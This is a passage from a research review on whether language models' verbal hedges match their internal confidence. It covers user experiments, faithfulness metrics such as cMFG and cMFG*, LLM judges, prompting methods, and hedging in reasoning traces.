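| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges where the AI was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
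| The original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

The AI's original messages were often vague and sometimes just repeated the Helper's instruction. People who saw only these messages accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description didn't change how confident the AI sounded, but it helped them reject wrong moves because they could compare the piece it described with the piece the Helper had asked for.

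For the third version, the researchers used the correct solutions to place hedges only on wrong moves. People accepted 34% of these moves, down from 59% with the description alone. Their acceptance of right moves hardly changed, and they decided about as well as people who could see the board.

A working system does not have the correct solutions, so in the fourth version the researchers added a hedge whenever the AI's own estimates were spread widely enough over the available pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. Poelitz and colleagues did not test this second drop separately, and with so few moves the true figure could be quite different. Still, it suggests that readers follow a misplaced hedge about as readily as a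 well-placed one, and that choosing what to hedge therefore matters at least as much as how the hedge is worded.

Hedging some moves could also make the others look safer, but the evidence is mixed. When the hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, acceptance of the wrong moves left unhedged rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. When the researchers chose which moves to hedge, it fell from 51% to 37%. If readers generally took a missing hedge as reassurance, both figures should have risen.

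The participants judged recordings, and nothing happened if they accepted a wrong move. The setting also gave them an advantage that someone asking about Marten doesn't have. A Helper can compare a description with the target pattern, but a user who doesn't know Marten's birthday has nothing to compare "12 March 1931" with, so the precise date doesn't help them spot an error.

### Showing which part is doubtful

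One of the people Warren interviewed suggested that a chatbot could put the less certain parts of its answer in bold and ask the user to fact-check them. This would settle a hedge's scope without any grammar. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tried something similar. Their 192 participants answered eight medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Four groups of 48 saw the same answers, either without any sign of uncertainty or with one of three displays:

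- a bar with a single score for the whole answer
- a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Shading single words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for those who saw no uncertainty. The diagram left agreement about the same but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked the links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest in the group that saw no uncertainty.

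Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. That would be welcome if the scores were good, but accuracy did not change, so there is no evidence that people checked less because they had less need to.

The experiment is weaker evidence about worded hedges. Each display had its own graphics and its own way of estimating uncertainty, so the differences between groups may come from these rather than from the level of detail. The word shading also showed how hard each word was to predict, which is not the same as doubt about a claim. A model may assign a high probability to Marten having been a botanist but still split its probability between the words "botanist" and "plant scientist". A hedge such as "possibly born in Graz" could work better than shading because it identifies the doubtful claim, but the results are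 a reason to test that before assuming it.

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. But in their experiment with 5,151 people, signs of confidence had only a small effect. Each participant saw a screenshot of one question with a right or wrong answer. The question was about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence in the form of a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how much sources agree.

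On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated answers with a sign of high confidence 3.77 on average and answers with a sign of low confidence 3.62. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, so the two sets of ratings overlapped almost entirely. People also rated wrong answers only slightly below right ones, and the wrong answers included a starting dose five times too high.

After the participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust in the chatbot. But trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a sign of high confidence, compared with 0.41 among those who had seen a sign of low confidence.

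### A hedge next to a detailed answer

Doubtful wording changed almost everyone's choice in Zhou's first experiment but barely changed the ratings in Warren's. One explanation is that Zhou's participants could judge only by the wording, while Warren's had a full answer with care instructions, a calculation or a dose. Kim's participants also saw full answers, and there first-person doubt lowered agreement by about six percentage points. These results suggest that readers give more weight to a detailed answer than to its hedge, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. For example, Zhou's participants had to choose between relying and checking, while Warren's gave a rating.

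Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied both hedging and detail in one experiment. They asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's response. Each person judged 24 statements. The brief responses contained one source and one fact, and the detailed ones had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Both kinds were written in hedged, neutral and emphatic tones, with words like "undoubtedly" in the emphatic versions.

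Detailed responses moved people's beliefs 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. Neutral responses moved them 5.8 points further than hedged ones, and emphatic responses 3.4 points further. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between detail and tone, so there was no sign that a hedge makes readers discount the extra detail or that detail makes them ignore the hedge.

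Their statistical model used the brief, hedged response as its baseline, so the effects of removing the hedge and adding detail can be roughly compared. Removing the hedge gained 5.8 points, and keeping it but adding detail gained 3.7, so the extra detail offset nearly two-thirds of the hedge's effect. Adding detail multiplied the odds of a complete change of mind by about 2.4, and removing the hedge multiplied them by about 2.1, so on this measure the detail offset the hedge fully. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a long, hedged answer can persuade readers about as well as a short, unhedged one.

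The researchers found no interaction, but they planned the sample to detect a fairly large one and could have missed a smaller one. Hedges also moved some readers away from the AI's position. This happened after 553 hedged responses, compared with 429 neutral and 425 emphatic ones.

In this experiment, more detail meant more evidence and the AI's factual answers were always correct, so it was reasonable for readers to defer to it. An exact date adds detail but no evidence. Steyvers and colleagues studied a closer case and found that people had more confidence in longer explanations than in shorter ones, even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers may also have more confidence in precise answers, but that remains a guess because none of these experiments tested it. A test would need to give readers the same hedge with three endings, "12 March 1931", "1931" and "around 1930", and ask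 them to estimate how likely each claim is to be true.

These studies also don't test memory. Participants made their judgements while they could see the answer or within the same session. Someone who reads "I'm not certain, but Ilse Marten was born on 12 March 1931" may take the doubt seriously at the time but remember only the date a week later.

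## Scoring whether the wording matches the model's confidence

Researchers who score thousands of answers can't survey readers about each one, so they use a second language model, called a judge, in place of the reader. The usual procedure comes from Yona and colleagues (2024).

### From an answer to a score

1. The model answers a factual question in one sentence.
2. The judge extracts the claim from the answer and scores its decisiveness.
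3. The model answers the same question 20 more times, and the judge extracts the claim from each new answer.
4. The judge decides whether each new claim contradicts the original one. The model's confidence is 1 minus the share that do.
5. The gap between decisiveness and confidence gives the faithfulness score.

For an answer with *n* claims, the formula is:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

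The procedure counts contradictions because models often give more detail in some answers than in others. If a model says "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half, a test that requires the answers to be equivalent would make it look unsure. Yona and colleagues count those answers as agreeing. They also treat a refusal as not contradicting any answer, which can inflate the confidence score. A model that names Graz in five of the 20 answers and declines in the other 15 gets a confidence of 1.0.

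Suppose another model's answer describes Ilse Marten as a botanist born in 1931 in Graz. Of the model's 20 further answers, one contradicts "botanist", eight contradict 1931 and 16 contradict Graz. Its confidence in the three claims is therefore 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. The table compares three ways of wording the answer.

| Wording | Decisiveness | Gaps | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims stated flatly | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.58 |
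| One blanket hedge over all three | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.30 | 0.72 |
| A separate hedge for each claim | 0.95, 0.65, 0.25 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97 |

The blanket hedge scores better than the flat statement because it more closely matches the model's confidence about the year and the town, which outweighs the needless doubt it adds about Marten's profession. But it doesn't help a reader decide which of the three claims to look up.

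Every claim has equal weight, so padding an answer also raises its score. If the flat answer included seven more claims that the model was sure of, its score would rise from 0.58 to 0.88, but the reader would be just as misled about Graz.

Twenty samples also give only a rough estimate of confidence. If the model's true rate of agreement on 1931 is 0.60, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.09, so even perfect wording would score only about 0.91 on that claim.

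### Averaging over confidence levels

A plain average of faithfulness over many questions can be misleadingly high for a model that is rarely unsure. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions without hedging, and its confidence is 1.0 on 90 of them and 0.2 on the other ten. Its average faithfulness is 0.92, although its wording greatly overstates its confidence on all ten questions where it needed to hedge.

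The cMFG score described earlier prevents this. Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), average the faithfulness in each bin, and average the ten results. The score estimates how faithful the model would be if its confidence were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

cMFG's weakness is that some bins may be empty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), describes filling empty bins with a score of 0.5. Eight bins are empty in the 100-question example, so the model's cMFG is 0.52. The filler also penalises good models. If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and its wording matches perfectly, six empty bins lower its score to 0.70.

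The 2026 refinement, cMFG*, sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into groups with equal numbers of answers, so no group is empty. It then averages the faithfulness in each group and weights that average by how much of the confidence range the group spans. The boundary between two groups is midway between the confidence levels of the neighbouring answers.

In the 100-question example with ten groups, the ten doubtful answers form one group, which spans 0.2 to 0.6. The next group spans 0.6 to 1.0, and the remaining eight have no width because every answer in them has a confidence of 1.0. The score is the average of 0.2 and 1.0, or 0.60. Ten answers carry half the weight in that average, so a cMFG* score can be unreliable when a model is rarely unsure.

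The two scores can differ considerably for the same model. Liu and colleagues report 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with cMFG and 0.70 with cMFG*, so comparing a cMFG figure from one study with a cMFG* figure from another would be a mistake.

### The 2024 results

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models, all long superseded, on two sets of questions. PopQA contains questions about often obscure people and works, such as who wrote a little-known film, and Natural Questions contains questions that real users asked.

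With a plain prompt, none of the models hedged, although even the best ones had an average confidence of about 0.8 on PopQA. Their cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the prompt asked them to hedge if unsure, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Adding worked examples to that prompt cut Gemini Ultra's score to 0.53 but raised GPT-4's from 0.58 to 0.63. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated.

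Asking a model to hedge can change its answer. In one example, a model first named Harold Pinter as the screenwriter of *The Dress*, but when asked to hedge, it said the writer was "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. A tester who adds a hedging instruction therefore has to estimate the model's confidence again for the new answer.

Another prompt asked for less specific answers when the model was unsure of the details, and the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. cMFG could hardly have risen even if the prompt had worked, because a vaguer answer raises the model's confidence in what it says, and cMFG is designed to exclude the effect of how often each level of confidence occurs. A model that asserts everything will score about 0.5 no matter how sensibly it chooses what to assert.

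### What a model can score by ignoring its confidence

Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline for cMFG, the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. That figure is right for a model that always sounds certain. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so is the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence. The average gap is then 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5.

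A constant medium hedge scores much higher. If every claim has a decisiveness of 0.5, no gap can be larger than 0.5, and the average gap is 0.25. The score is then 0.75, even though the hedge doesn't vary with the model's confidence. In general, a constant decisiveness of *d* gives an average gap of (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²)/2, which is smallest when *d* is 0.5.

Liu and colleagues say that any constant level of expressed confidence gives a faithfulness of 0.5, but when the model's actual confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, only a constant 0 or 1 gives that score. Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 for a random level of decisiveness. That is right if the model picks either 0 or 1 at random, but if it picks evenly from the whole range, it scores 0.67.

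Gemini Ultra's 0.70, the best result of 2024, is therefore lower than the score it could have received by saying that every answer had a 50% chance of being right. The comparison is approximate because real answers aren't spread evenly across the confidence range.

The baseline for cMFG* changes with the model's range of confidence. The table shows scores for one-claim answers, with confidence spread evenly over the range and a score of 0.5 for empty bins.

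| Wording | Either score, range 0 to 1 | cMFG, range 0.6 to 1.0 | cMFG*, range 0.6 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always decisive | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Constant hedge at the middle of the range | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Perfect match | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

For such answers, a model that always uses the same hedge, set at the middle of its confidence range, scores a cMFG* of at least 0.75, and the narrower the range, the higher the score. A cMFG* of 0.80 could come from a model that chooses its hedges fairly well or from one that never hedges and is rarely very unsure.

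Anyone reporting either score should therefore also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, or show a reliability diagram. For example, Gani and colleagues scored the working that reasoning models write out before their final answers. When confidence was estimated by resampling, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B had average cMFG* scores of 0.66 and 0.67, which look moderately good. But the rank correlation between decisiveness and that confidence averaged only 0.10 across the study's models and tasks, so readers could learn almost nothing from the wording about which parts of the working had low confidence.

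Correlation isn't enough by itself either. If the answer about Marten had decisiveness scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, the scores would rank the three claims correctly but greatly understate the model's confidence in her profession. The answer's faithfulness would be 0.75, barely above the blanket hedge's 0.72.

A reliability diagram shows both problems. It groups answers by the model's confidence and plots the average confidence expressed in words for each group. The line is diagonal if the wording matches the model's confidence perfectly, and flat if the model always uses the same hedge. In Liu and colleagues' diagrams for PopQA, models not trained with their method matched worst at low confidence, where a reader most needs a warning.

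### Scoring longer answers

The 2024 procedure assumes one claim per answer. Longer answers may mention different facts from one sample to the next, so there may be nothing to compare a claim with. Liu and colleagues instead ask a judge whether each sentence of the original answer is consistent with each of the 20 new answers as a whole. "No" counts as a full contradiction, and a verdict that is neither yes nor no counts as half a contradiction.

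The confidence assigned to a claim still depends on how the judge treats omissions. Suppose only one answer mentions that a street in Graz is named after Marten. The other 20 neither support nor contradict this, so the confidence in it could be anything from 0 to 1.

Scoring whole sentences can also hide differences in confidence between claims. If the judge marks "Ilse Marten was a botanist, born in 1931 in Graz" as inconsistent whenever any part is contradicted, the model's confidence in the whole sentence is at most 0.20. The wording that best matches that score would cast heavy doubt on her profession, even though the model's confidence in that claim is 0.95. Splitting the answer into claims before scoring, as in the earlier annotation of Marten's biography, avoids this.

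Gani and colleagues keep the text up to a given step, have the model continue from there ten times, and count how many continuations are consistent with the original step. This suits long reasoning, where later steps depend on earlier ones, but it can hide doubt that a step inherits from earlier ones. If a biography has already given 1931 as Marten's birth year and 1958 as the year she joined the herbarium, nearly every continuation will give her age on joining as 27. The model's confidence in her age will look close to 1.0, although both years are doubtful. Resampling the whole answer would be more likely to expose that doubt.

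### Does the judge read hedges as people do?

Yona and colleagues checked the judge's two jobs separately. For contradictions, they labelled 100 examples themselves. Confidence scores based on their labels correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the judge's. For decisiveness, they rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely" and compared the judge's average score for each phrase with a survey of the probabilities people assign to it. The judge's scores generally agreed with the middle half of people's responses. This supports using the judge to score single phrases in short answers, but not several hedges scattered over a paragraph.

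Longer texts seem harder to score. Gani and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.88 on 300 short answers but only 0.63 on 759 longer texts. The squared errors they report imply a typical error of about 0.14 on the short answers and 0.19 on the longer texts.

Random errors largely cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias does not, and correlation can't detect it. If a judge scored every hedge 0.14 too high, up to the maximum of 1.0, its scores could still correlate nearly perfectly with people's. Yet the score for the separately hedged answer about Marten would fall from 0.97 to 0.86. The bias could also change how models rank if some use the phrases that the judge misreads more often than others do.

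The set-up can matter as much as the choice of judge. On short answers, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with people's when it scored answers one at a time, and 0.83 when it scored them in batches of 20. Perhaps it judges hedges better when it can compare them. Liu and colleagues used this model as their judge after running their own check against human judgements.

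The judge's instructions can also distort its scores. Yona and colleagues ask the judge how likely a claim is to be true, while Gani and colleagues ask how assertive a statement is. The two questions can get different answers. For example, "There is almost no chance that Marten was born in Linz" is very assertive, but it makes the claim that she was born there sound very unlikely.

One of the worked examples that Gani and colleagues give their judge has this problem. The sentence says there is "little chance that anyone other than" a named novelist directed a film, and its rating is 0.129, about what people assign to "little chance" alone. But a reader who wanted to know who directed the film would take the sentence as strong support for the novelist. Before relying on a judge, it is worth testing it on some negated sentences to see which claim it scores.

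### Other ways to define what a hedge means

A single decisiveness score hides disagreement between readers. Suppose a model's confidence in a claim is 0.6, and it uses a phrase that half of readers take to mean 0.3 and half take to mean 0.9. The average reading is 0.6, so there appears to be no gap between the wording and the model's confidence, even though every reader misjudges that confidence by 0.3.

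*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedged statement by a distribution of the confidence that readers might perceive in it. It uses a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose mean gives the average reading and whose concentration shows how closely readers agree. Three small language models stand in for the readers, and each scores every statement three times. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, but their prompt included people's ratings of hedges from the same benchmark, so they were partly given the information they were tested on.

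Yeh and colleagues also propose a score called Faithfulness Divergence, which estimates how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right. To calculate it, they treat the distribution as a prior belief, update it with the outcome, and multiply how far the belief moves by the concentration. In one comparison, wrong answers that sounded confident to all the judges averaged 2.93, while those that sounded somewhat less confident, and on which the judges disagreed, averaged 0.49.

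Despite its name, this score compares the wording with the facts, not with the model's confidence, so it belongs with factual calibration. It also penalizes wrong answers less when their hedges are ambiguous, because disagreement among readers lowers the penalty. Yeh and colleagues warn against using it as a training objective or as the only target. A simpler way to use their distributions for faithful calibration would be to average the gap over readers, which would give the ambiguous phrase above a gap of 0.3.

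Liu and Cohan instead defined each marker by how the model uses it, regardless of how readers interpret it, and calculated the average intrinsic confidence behind it. If a model uses "probably" only when its confidence is about 0.95, then "probably" means 0.95 for that model. This shows whether the wording contains usable information, even if the model uses words unusually. But someone who takes "probably" to mean 0.7 will still be misled, at least until they have used the model enough to learn how it uses the word. Yona's score is the better guide for new users, while a marker's average is more useful for deciding whether a model needs new hedges or only a translation of its existing ones.

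### What the score misses

Because the formula scores each claim separately, it cannot detect a contradiction between two sentences. Suppose a model's confidence that Marten was born in Graz is 0.75. One answer describes her as "possibly" born there (decisiveness 0.5) and later mentions "her native Graz" (decisiveness 1.0). Another answer gives Graz as her birthplace twice without hedging (decisiveness 1.0 each time). The gap between confidence and decisiveness is 0.25 for all four claims, so both answers score 0.75, although only the first contradicts itself. Detecting such contradictions requires a separate check that compares claims about the same fact.

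Yona and colleagues leave out doubt expressed by listing alternatives, such as "either Graz or Linz", although one worked example in their judge's prompt splits an either-or answer into two claims, each with a decisiveness of 0.5. They also tried to exclude ambiguous questions, where the right response may be to ask what the user meant.

The faithfulness score also excludes refusals, so it doesn't show whether the model declined the right questions. In the 2024 tests, about 10% of responses to the prompt that asked for hedging gave no answer, compared with 1% for the plain prompt.

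Finally, a model can get a perfect score for a firmly held error. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned a false belief from conspiracy forums and repeats it every time. Stating the belief without hedging would be perfectly faithful. A hedge could make the model look better calibrated, but it would hide how firmly the model holds the belief. They see this as a reason to separate faithfulness from factual calibration.

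## How far current models' wording departs from their confidence

Most models state nearly everything flatly unless asked to express doubt. *MetaFaith* covers 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models answered questions from ten datasets on subjects including trivia, mathematics and science. When they were not asked to hedge, their average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no epistemic marker, and their decisiveness was close to 1.0 even when the model gave conflicting answers on resampling.

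Newer open models behave in much the same way. In tests that Sadi and colleagues ran in May 2026, about three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, with the share ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely".

The models hedged more often when they were wrong, on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but this does little to help a reader tell them apart (AUROC 0.56). If a reader picks one wrong answer and one right answer at random, there is a 22% chance that only the wrong one has a hedge and an 8% chance that only the right one does. In the other 70% of pairs, both have a hedge or neither does, so the reader has to guess. Counting half of those guesses as correct gives 0.57, close to the published figure, which used three levels of wording.

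When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from questions, models hedged hardly more often. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" About a third of the time, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. When they answered anyway, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which was not statistically significant. Only 27 of these 471 answers named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing. The researchers had prompted the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging.

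### What a prompt can repair

The simplest fix is to ask the model to express its doubt. *MetaFaith* compares four short requests that do this. With the best prompt for each model and dataset, average cMFG rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, and no single wording was best for every model. The researchers then tried 12 strategies that were more elaborate, including worked examples, personas and permission to use filler words, on five models. The best of these raised a model's average by at most 0.08. Some strategies lowered scores. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 0.58 to 0.53 when it answered first and revised afterwards.

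Later training may have made the open Tulu3 8B model slightly better at following requests to hedge, but it did not make the model's unprompted wording more faithful. Across three successive stages of training, the model's average score with the best prompts rose from 0.52 to 0.53 and then 0.55. Without a request to hedge, its score was 0.40 at the first two stages and 0.38 at the last.

MetaFaith's method is to tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes an instruction to this effect, which goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The most effective version also gives examples of hedges. Results barely varied across 20 differently worded instructions. Across the ten datasets, the method raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request, and by up to 0.30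 with no request.

The table shows cMFG scores on PopQA, the dataset about people and works that are often obscure. The ranges cover instructions written by the two models.

| Model | No request | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
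| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

For the fourth column, the researchers removed the description of the model's self-awareness and kept the hedging examples. This preserved between half and three-quarters of the gain over a simple request, so much of the improvement seems to come from showing the model hedges to use.

If a model's confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, it could get 0.75, the highest score in the table, by attaching the same medium hedge to every claim. A prompt could therefore raise a score from 0.50 to 0.75 by making a model more tentative about everything, which wouldn't help anyone see which answers are doubtful.

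Liu and Cohan found some evidence of this when they gave four models an instruction of the same type. In all four, the spread in average confidence between different markers shrank, by 29% to 55%. A reader who knew how each model used its hedges could have learned less from them than before.

Annotators preferred the answers that MetaFaith produced over answers to a simple request in 83% of comparisons, and they agreed closely with one another. However, annotators can prefer an answer's tone without knowing how confident the model was.

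Studies disagree about how this kind of prompting affects accuracy. According to *MetaFaith*, accuracy stays largely the same as with a simple request to hedge, but that comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by asking for hedges at all. Liu and colleagues, all five of whom also worked on *MetaFaith*, wrote in 2026 that this kind of prompting "degrades task accuracy". Gani and colleagues found that it improved accuracy in reasoning models. Anyone who adds such an instruction should therefore measure its effect on accuracy for their own model and questions.

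*MetaFaith* also reports that methods designed for factual calibration can sharply reduce faithful calibration. One of them, SAR, estimates uncertainty from token probabilities and gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. With SAR, cMFG fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.17.

Bad wording alone can't explain scores that low. Even a model that sounded certain whenever its confidence was below 0.5, and certain of the opposite whenever it was above, would score at least 0.20 on one-claim answers spread over all ten confidence bins. Empty bins may have been counted as zero. Some scores for models that weren't asked to hedge are also below 0.20, including 0.00 for GPT-4o-Mini on one dataset, so part of the average gain from asking may come from how the scores were calculated. The PopQA scores don't have this problem.

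### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

Users can learn what a model's unusual hedges mean only if the model uses them consistently. Liu and Cohan tested this by measuring the model's average confidence when it used each hedge on one set of questions, then checking how well those averages predicted its confidence on other questions.

For GPT-5, the dictionary was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on questions from other datasets. All 13 models had larger errors on other datasets. Part of the shift is related to difficulty, since GPT-5's confidence when it used a given marker tended to be higher on datasets where it was more accurate. Someone who learned from easy questions how confident GPT-5 is when it says "probably" would therefore trust the word too much on hard ones.

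Gemini 3.1 Pro's dictionary transferred best, with an error of 0.08 on the same dataset and 0.12 on others. This may be because the dictionary would predict nearly the same confidence whichever hedge the model used, since the spread of the averages for its markers was only 8% of their mean. The ranking of its markers was also less consistent across datasets than any other model's.

Liu and Cohan trace much of the mismatch to markers that usually go with high confidence. Models seem to use these phrases automatically, even in answers they are unsure of, while markers that go with lower average confidence are more likely to reflect real doubt. A tester looking for hedges that don't reflect doubt could therefore start with a model's most confident-sounding phrases.

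A model's hedges can separate right answers from wrong ones better when another system helps choose the hedges. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) had models answer questions using retrieved facts that were sometimes missing or wrong. The models first wrote short notes about what they already knew. A small trained network estimated how reliable each note was and added "I am confident", "I believe" or "I am not sure, but possibly" to it. The model then wrote an answer that separated the retrieved information from its own knowledge, and Pham and Tran prompted it to match the notes' hedges.

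The table shows how often the part based on the model's own knowledge was right, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% (626) | 70.9% (1,025) |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% (120) | 51.2% (484) |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% (99) | 30.0% (237) |
| None of these | 58.7% (1,758) | 61.1% (712) |

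Accuracy falls with each step down in stated confidence, so both models can convey a useful signal if given one. The result doesn't show that they would use such hedges unaided. Qwen used none of these phrases in 67% of its answers, despite the instruction.

Plain answers, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, were right less often than those worded with confidence. Participants in Zhou's experiment relied on both kinds equally, so they would have trusted these plain answers too much. A system that marks only its doubtful claims therefore has to mark them consistently, or readers will take every unhedged claim as confident.

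### Doubt in the written reasoning

The working that reasoning models write out often contains remarks such as "wait" or "maybe", and readers may take these as a sign of how sure the model is. Gani and colleagues compared the decisiveness of each step with three estimates of the model's confidence:

- an estimate from token probabilities, which is high when the model strongly favours a few possible next tokens
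- an estimate that also uses the model's internal activations and carries doubt forward from earlier steps
- resampling from the previous step

On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's wording either nearly matched its confidence or greatly understated it, depending on how confidence was estimated. Its reasoning had an average decisiveness of 0.55, while its average confidence was 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.70 by resampling and 0.82 by the estimate that uses activations. The model got only 11% of the questions right, so it was far too confident by all three estimates.

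Across models and tasks, decisiveness correlated most strongly with the estimate from token probabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for individual steps, compared with 0.21 for the estimate from activations and 0.16 for the one from resampling. The 0.45 may partly reflect the wording itself, because hesitant text can be harder to predict token by token. The researchers also had to convert the token-probability estimate to a scale from 0 to 1, which they did by dividing it by 8 and capping the result, so its exact gap from decisiveness depends on that choice.

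Training a model to reason can make its wording more hesitant without lowering its confidence. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on mathematics and science reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence rose slightly whether estimated from activations or from token probabilities. They did not report an estimate from resampling. Its cMFG* fell from 0.82 to 0.53 with the activation estimate and from 0.80 to 0.60 with token probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B changed in a similar way.

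The fine-tuned models had learned from text full of self-questioning, so they may have copied its style along with its methods. If so, much of the "wait" and "maybe" in their reasoning might not reflect actual uncertainty. MetaFaith's instructions didn't fix this kind of mismatch, as average cMFG* hardly changed when Gani and colleagues gave them to reasoning models.

### Hedges in the reasoning as a warning

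Even so, hedges in the reasoning can help predict errors. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested seven reasoning models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each model, they used 90 samples of its reasoning to build lists of hedges and of phrases that signal checking, such as "let me check". They then divided the number of hedges by the number of checking phrases plus one, so reasoning with six hedges and two checks scores 2. A higher score predicts a greater risk of error.

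The clearest result is that when the reasoning contained no hedges, the final answer was right 96.1% of the time. These cases made up 25.4% of the total. The paper's other figures imply that the models got about 80% of all questions right, so answers that followed hedged reasoning were still right about three-quarters of the time. Hedges are therefore only a weak reason to reject an answer, though their absence is a good reason to trust it.

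Pandey and colleagues checked the 54 errors in the unhedged group by hand. They attributed most to grading mistakes or ambiguous questions and counted only eight as genuine failures. This raises the group's accuracy to 99.4%, but that figure isn't comparable with the uncorrected figures for the other answers.

The rule also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced unhedged reasoning for 53.3% of questions and got 98.1% of those right. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only seven of the 775 questions and got four right. Difficulty may explain part of the result, since easy questions tend to need less reasoning, which leaves less room for hedges. Reasoning length alone predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.75 for the ratio of hedges to checks.

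Gani and colleagues found that wording was only weakly related to confidence as measured by resampling. This can be true alongside Pandey and colleagues' finding because Gani's study compared individual steps with the model's confidence, while Pandey's compared whole stretches of reasoning with the correct answer. A model that hedges more on hard questions will give a useful warning of errors even if it hedges on the wrong steps.

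### Whether the doubt reaches the answer

Most users read the final answer more closely than the reasoning, if they see the reasoning at all. Suppose a model considers 1929, 1931 and 1932 as Ilse Marten's birth year and settles on 1931 without finding any new evidence. If its answer says only "Marten was born in 1931", a user who reads only the answer can't tell that the model was unsure.

*SELFDOUBT* offers indirect evidence that a model's stated confidence can differ from the doubt expressed in its reasoning. The models gave a percentage for their confidence in each final answer. By itself, this percentage had an average AUROC of 0.75, about the same as the ratio of hedges to checks in the reasoning. Combining the two raised the average to 0.79 and improved on the percentage alone in 16 of 21 tests, which suggests that the percentage did not capture all the useful doubt in the reasoning.

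The models may have lost this information because they state confidence in round numbers, which can't express small differences. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions and percentages, so it can't show how often a doubt in the reasoning becomes a hedge in an ordinary sentence. Gani and colleagues scored the reasoning steps, which doesn't show this either.

Some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which can also leave out doubt expressed in the full text. Pandey and colleagues found no hedges in 35.4% of the summaries they tested, compared with 17.7% of full reasoning texts. They attribute the difference to compression, although the summaries and the full texts came from different models.

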